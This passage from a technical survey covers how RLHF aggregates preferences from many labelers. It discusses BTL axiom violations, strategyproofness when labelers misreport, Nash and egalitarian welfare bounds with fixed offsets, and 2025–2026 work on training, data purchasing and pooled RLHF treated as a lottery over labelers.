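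Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, started from properties an aggregate ranking should have. One is that if everyone prefers a to b, the learned reward should rank a above b. They proved that BTL fitting and a broad class of similar methods can violate even this when the reward must be linear in the features.

For example, suppose two labelers have the same tastes, but one is four times as consistent. The first gives two features weights of 8 and 4, and the second gives them weights of 2 and 1. Each labeler makes the same number of comparisons between a response with one unit of either feature and a response with neither. Fitting a single reward to the pooled comparisons gives weights of about 2.76 and 1.79. Response a has one unit of the first feature, and response b has 1.8 units of the second. Both labelers prefer a, by 8 to 7.2 and by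 2 to 1.8, but the fitted reward ranks b higher, by 3.22 to 2.76. A reward model that could score every response separately would avoid this mistake if it had enough data on all pairs, because a would win more often than b against every rival.

Ge and colleagues proposed a rule that ranks responses mainly by how many rivals each beats in majority votes and never overrides a unanimous preference. Like the von Neumann winner, it limits how much the strength of one party's preferences can affect the result.

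### Labelers who misreport

Apart from Park and colleagues' mechanism, these methods assume that labelers answer truthfully. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study labelers who answer in whatever way gets them the policy they want. They call a method strategyproof if no labeler can gain by answering according to a false reward, whatever the others do.

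The utilitarian rule from the 2024 version fails this test with two labelers and two responses. Response a is worth 1/2 to each labeler, and response b is worth 3/4 to labeler 1 and nothing to labeler 2. If both are honest, a wins by 1 to 3/4. But labeler 1 can answer as if it disliked the feature that labeler 2 values, which makes a appear worthless to labeler 1. The total for a drops to 1/2 and b wins. Labeler 1's true value rises from 1/2 to 3/4, while labeler 2's falls from 1/2 to zero. The same lie works under MaxMin-RLHF if b is worth 3/8 to labeler 2. The honest minimums are 1/2 for a and 3/8 for b, but the lie lowers a's minimum to zero, so b wins.

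Pessimism does not help, because it protects against having too little data, and a labeler who lies consistently can supply plenty of data. In these examples the algorithm has unlimited comparisons and learns the false reward perfectly.

Lies that benefit a party can also be hard to detect. Suppose the three parties' true gaps are +3, −2 and −2, so the utilitarian rule picks the second response. The first party can reverse this by answering as if its gap were +5, which only requires choosing its favorite 99.3% of the time instead of 95.3%. Under the BTL model, those answers look the same as honest answers from a party with more at stake.

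Kleine Buening and colleagues also construct a case in which one labeler destroys almost all of the welfare by lying. The other labelers have weak preferences for a good response. The liar pretends to care as much as the model allows about a feature that matters to nobody. The rule then switches to a response that is nearly worthless to everyone, and the liar gains very little from the change.

Ruling out such lies entirely can greatly reduce welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method with k labelers achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare. The proof uses the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, under which a strategyproof rule that can select three or more outcomes must always pick the favorite of one fixed voter. Suppose one response is worth almost 1 to that voter and 1 to everybody else, and another is worth 1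 to that voter and almost nothing to the rest. The rule picks the second, so total welfare is about 1 instead of about k. The limit also applies to methods that choose by lottery. With ten labelers, guaranteeing honesty can therefore lose 90% of the achievable welfare, although the loss would be smaller if the labelers disagreed less sharply.

They settle for approximate honesty and assume that policies can adjust each feature independently, so that the achievable combinations fill a box. The algorithm estimates every labeler's reward weights separately, takes the median weight for each feature and chooses a policy pessimistically. Under this assumption, the best policy pushes each feature up or down according to the sign of its median weight. A labeler who wants more of a feature already has a positive weight on it, so exaggerating that weight cannot turn a negative median positive. Estimation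 errors leave some room for manipulation, but the possible gain shrinks in proportion to √(d/n) if the labeler's data cover all policies well.

The box assumption excludes the cases that the impossibility theorem relies on, in which choosing one response means giving up the others. The assumption describes language models poorly, since an answer cannot be both as detailed and as brief as possible. The theorem also considers only one labeler deviating at a time, so it does not cover groups that coordinate their answers.

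The chosen policy can also fail to approach the utilitarian optimum as the numbers of labelers and comparisons grow, contrary to what Kleine Buening and colleagues claim. Their proof relies on the median weight approaching the average for any distribution with sufficiently thin tails, but this is false for skewed distributions. If a third of labelers give a feature a weight of +5 and the rest give it −2, the average is positive and the median is −2. The algorithm then steers the policy away from a feature that raises average welfare, however many labelers there are.

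Even where the median and the average agree, a small bound requires a lot of data. The bound has one term of order √(d/k) and another of order k√(d/n). With only ten features, bringing each term down to 0.1 would take 1,000 labelers making a billion comparisons each, ignoring constants and logarithms and assuming good coverage. Park and colleagues' approach instead pays labelers for honest answers, but Kleine Buening and colleagues consider such payments impractical in many real applications.

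## 2025 to 2026: from welfare bounds to training and data collection

The 2024 bounds grow with the number of parties, M, largely because of how Zhong and colleagues measured welfare. With modified definitions, the utilitarian, Nash and egalitarian rules all have a bound of the same form, without the factor M:

suboptimality ≲ (error bound for each party's reward) × C*

Here C* depends only on how well the data cover the best policy.

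The table lists the changes this takes. They alter what the welfare functions measure and do nothing to make the learned rewards more accurate.

| | 2024 version | Modified definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian welfare | Sum of values | Mean of values |
| Nash welfare | Product of gains | Geometric mean of values |
| Zero reward | Each party's worst response | A fixed offset, C0, added to every reward |
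| Nash welfare over many prompts | Combine the parties on each prompt, then average | Average each party's value over prompts, then combine |
| Coverage needed | Best policy, plus worst responses for Nash and egalitarian | Best policy |

### Where the factor M went

Under the modified definitions, a party's value is its average reward under the policy, plus C0. The designer chooses C0, so it adds no estimation error. The algorithm no longer has to estimate how bad each party's worst response is, so it doesn't need data on responses nobody would want.

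The utilitarian and egalitarian cases are then simple, because the error in a mean or a minimum is at most the largest error in any party's value.

The Nash rule takes one more step. Write G for the geometric mean of the values u₁, …, u_M, which is the M-th root of their product. Raising u_m by a small amount h raises G by about

h × G / (M × u_m)

The M in the denominator turns the sum of the parties' errors into an average. The remaining ratio, G/u_m, is a problem only when some party's value is close to zero. For example, if two parties have values of 1 and 0.0001, G is 0.01. Raising the second value to 0.0004 doubles G to 0.02. This change of 0.01 is more than 60 times the average error of 0.00015.

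The offset prevents this. If rewards lie between −BL and BL and C0 is larger than BL, the ratio is at most (C0 + BL) / (C0 − BL). With BL = 1, this bound is 21 for an offset of 1.1, 3 for an offset of 2 and about 1.2 for an offset of 10. Treating the ratio as a constant is reasonable because it doesn't grow with M, unlike the factor omitted from the 2024 Nash bound.

A guarantee of approximate Pareto efficiency would still weaken as M grows. With 24 parties, doubling one party's value while leaving the others unchanged raises the geometric mean by only 2.9%, so a learned policy can be within 3% of the best Nash welfare even when such an improvement is available.

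### A larger offset makes the Nash rule more utilitarian

The offset can also change which policy the Nash rule picks. In the earlier example, two parties value policy X at (9, 1), Y at (6, 3) and Z at (4, 4), and the Nash rule picks Y. Adding 20 to every value gives products of 609 for X, 598 for Y and 576 for Z, so the rule picks X, the most unequal of the three. Any offset above 9 causes this switch. The utilitarian and egalitarian choices stay the same, because every value rises by the same amount.

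This isn't a quirk of the example. When C0 is large compared with the rewards, the geometric mean is approximately

C0 + (mean reward) − (variance of the rewards across parties) / (2 × C0)

The last term is the penalty for inequality, and it shrinks as the offset C0 grows. With a large enough C0, the Nash rule is nearly the same as the utilitarian rule. A large C0 also makes the ratio in the bound small, so a developer who wants a tight guarantee should choose a large one. A developer who wants the Nash rule to protect worse-off parties should choose a small one, and the bound provides no basis for deciding between the two.

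A common offset also leaves the original problem with zeros unsolved. With linear rewards, adding the same vector v to the features of every response shifts party m's rewards by θ_m·v, which differs from party to party. The comparisons stay the same, so no one can tell from the data which version of the features is right, but the Nash and egalitarian choices can change, just as they did when only party 2's values went up by 10. Measuring gains from each party's worst response canceled such shifts. A fixed offset does not cancel them, but it relies on a condition on the data that a developer is more likely to meet.

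### Trading one prompt against another

The order of averaging also matters. Suppose two prompts are equally common, and a policy gives two parties values of (1, 0) on one and (0, 1) on the other. An alternative gives (0.4, 0.4) on both. The 2024 Nash objective multiplied the parties' gains on each prompt before averaging over prompts, so if these values are the gains, the first policy scores 0 and the alternative 0.16. If values are averaged over prompts first, each party gets 0.5 from the first policy and 0.4 from the alternative, so the first policy ranks higher under all three rules, whatever the offset.

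A good argument for averaging first is that both parties would choose the first policy if they expected to see both prompts. Averaging first also lets parties trade, so that each gets its way on the questions it cares about most.

The argument is weaker when a party is a large group whose members ask different things, because a member who asks only one kind of question doesn't benefit from better answers to another. Averaging also weights prompts by how often they occur, so a party's value barely drops if it fares terribly on a rare question. Multiplying prompt by prompt guarded against this, but it also rejected trades that everyone would accept. The utilitarian rule gives the same result whether averaging over prompts comes before or after combining the parties.

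### A lower bound from identical parties

The modified definitions also remove the factor M from the lower bound. The 2024 proof used M copies of the same party, so the mean, geometric mean and minimum of their values all equal the value for one party. If the copies also hold the same comparisons with the same answers, their M datasets contain no more information than one. The problem then reduces to learning for a single party with r unknown weights, where no algorithm can guarantee a loss much below C* × √(r/n).

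Copying the data matters because if identical parties answered independently, an algorithm could pool their M × n comparisons and cut the error by a factor of √M. But the upper bound benefits from sharing because different parties' errors average out, so the two bounds describe rather different situations.

When there are many parties, the upper bound is of order C* × r/√n. A gap of √r to the lower bound remains, as it did in 2024. With r = 10, closing it would cut the data requirement by a factor of ten. The gap comes from the error bound for the individual rewards, not from the welfare rule.

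### Training a language model on a welfare function

A language model has too many possible policies to score one at a time, so a developer needs a way to search for a good one.

Averaging over prompts first makes part of this easier. Pessimism requires finding the lowest welfare that any plausible combination of rewards would give. Under the 2024 Nash objective, a party's worst reward on one prompt might not be its worst on another, and the harm from lowering it depended on the other parties' gains on that prompt. Averaging first gives each party a single value, and welfare rises with each party's value. The algorithm can therefore find each party's lowest plausible value separately and then combine these values.

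Finding the policy with the highest score is harder. For a weighted sum of rewards, a developer who has already trained one model per reward, with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, can combine those models while generating text, without further training. The best model for the weighted sum gives each response a probability proportional to the product of the separate models' probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight. No such formula exists for the Nash or egalitarian rule.

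Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, get around this by solving a series of weighted-sum problems. They define a target, the set of reward combinations whose welfare is at least c. In each round, their algorithm takes the average rewards achieved so far, finds the nearest point in the target and uses the direction toward it as the weights for the next round. Suppose the target requires both rewards to be at least 3 and the current average is (5, 1). The nearest point is (5, 3), so the next round puts all its weight on the second reward. The final policy is a mixture of the policies from all the rounds.

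They also object that the 2024 method requires retraining the language model whenever the welfare rule changes. The fitted rewards can be reused. Their practical version only recombines existing models. To set the zero point of each reward, they assume in their theory that a known baseline model earns the same average reward C on every objective. A developer would still have to justify treating the baseline as equally good for everyone.

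Xiong and Singh fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023, using ready-made reward models for harmlessness, helpfulness and humor. One set of experiments tested ten combinations of objectives and weights under a rule halfway between utilitarian and Nash, and the projection method came closest to the target in nine. However, two of the three methods it was compared with were built only to maximize weighted sums. The third maximized the nonlinear welfare directly but replaced negative rewards with zero, so training had no signal about how to improve them. Xiong and Singh suspect this explains its poor results. An offset like C0 would avoid the problem, but it would also change how the rule ranks outcomes.

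The revised paper also compares its method with MaxMin-RLHF on the egalitarian rule, with mixed results. For harmlessness and helpfulness, the lower of the two rewards was 0.034 with the paper's method and −0.135 with MaxMin-RLHF. For harmlessness and humor, MaxMin-RLHF did slightly better, at 1.146 against 1.097, although the paper describes its own results as better overall. The main experiments don't include the Nash rule, and the rewards represent qualities of a response rather than groups of people who disagree.

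### Whose answers to pay for

All of these bounds assume a fixed dataset with n comparisons from each party. In practice, somebody has to decide whose answers to collect. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, apply the welfare functions of the 2024 version to that decision. They assume that an AI model can predict everyone's preferences from a short profile, though more accurately for some people than for others, and that the developer can collect real answers for only a fraction of the comparisons.

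Here a person's value measures how accurate their training labels are. It equals 1 minus the average squared error of the AI's predicted probabilities, counting the error as zero wherever the developer buys the real answer. The algorithm uses three other language models to estimate where the predictions are wrong, then repeatedly picks the answer whose purchase would raise estimated welfare most. The paper proves that this greedy procedure finds the best set of purchases if the estimates are taken as given. The developer can give a chosen group extra weight and separately set how strongly the rule favors people with inaccurate labels.

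With real answers for 20% of comparisons, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on the mixture achieved 75–86% of the improvement in average predictive accuracy that a full set of real answers would bring. The "real" answers in these training experiments were synthetic, since the dataset consists of role-played personas. In a small test of written responses, 13 human raters gave the method's outputs about the same average rank as those from full labeling, but ranked full labeling first more often.

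The choice of welfare function mattered much less than the choice of informative questions. Doubling the weight on a randomly chosen tenth of the personas raised the accuracy of their labels by 9 to 10 percentage points, mostly because it spent over a third of the budget on them. But making the rule strongly averse to inequality, without favoring any group, raised label accuracy for the worst-represented tenth by less than 0.3 points. In the two collections where Ding and colleagues compared four welfare settings, the trained policies' scores differed by at most 0.13 points on each measure. Choosing questions by their method instead of at random raised scores by at least 0.37 points.

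Part of the explanation may be another offset, the 0.5 that the method adds to everyone's value before applying the welfare function. In the African collection, the average persona starts at 0.82 and the bottom tenth at 0.77. Even under the strongly inequality-averse setting, an improvement for someone at the lower level counts only about 25% more than an equal improvement for someone at the average. Without the offset, it would count 44% more. The starting values are also close together, so there is little inequality for any rule to correct. Bakker and colleagues suggested a similar reason for their null result with consensus statements.

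### Pooled training as a lottery over labelers

A developer who simply pools the comparisons still gives people unequal influence. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) work out how much influence each labeler gets. They consider a model that chooses between two options at a time and summarize its behavior with an "impact" vector, which lists how much more of each feature the model delivers than a coin flip would. If preferences are linear in the features, a person's welfare is the sum of these amounts, weighted by how much that person values each feature.

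The coin flip is the zero point for each person's rewards. The calculation uses only the difference in reward between two options, so the unknown constant in each person's rewards cancels and there is no need to estimate a worst response.

The main theorem shows that the achievable impacts form a convex set with flat sides, and that each impact inside it corresponds to exactly one setting of the model's relevant parameters. Maximizing average welfare then means finding the point in this set farthest in the direction of people's average preferences.

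Pooled RLHF generally produces a different result. At the best fit, each feature has the same average across the model's predicted choices as across the recorded ones. Wojtowicz and colleagues conclude that the model has the same expected impact as a procedure that answers each question by picking one of that question's labelers at random and copying their choice. Someone who supplies twice as many comparisons is twice as likely to be picked, so the makeup of the labeling pool works like a distribution of votes, even if nobody intended it to.

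When the three parties with reward gaps of +5, −2 and −2 supply equal numbers of comparisons, the pooled model picks the first response 41% of the time, while a utilitarian would always pick it. The result assumes that questions in deployment resemble those in training and that the model samples responses according to its fitted probabilities. A policy that always takes the higher-scoring response would never pick the first one.

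If labelers never err, this lottery is strategyproof, because a labeler who might be drawn can do no better than give their real choice. With BTL noise it is only approximately strategyproof, because someone who would honestly choose an option 60% of the time can gain by choosing it every time. Encouraging honesty this way again reduces welfare, and the loss has no upper limit in the worst case, when a few people care intensely about something that most people mildly oppose.

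The same framework lets a developer maximize average welfare while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. The solution is still a weighted sum, with extra weight on the people who would otherwise fall below the minimum. Setting the minimum as high as possible gives an egalitarian policy that is also Pareto efficient, which the 2024 egalitarian rule didn't guarantee.

Wojtowicz and colleagues computed these policies from real human choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model responses, but did not train a language model on the results. In the language model data, which cover 2,387 people, the utilitarian policy, pooled RLHF and the strategyproof lottery all left some people worse off than a coin flip would. A floor removed the worst of this harm but lowered average welfare, and higher floors lowered it more. A small number of people whose preferences conflicted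 with most others' accounted for this loss.
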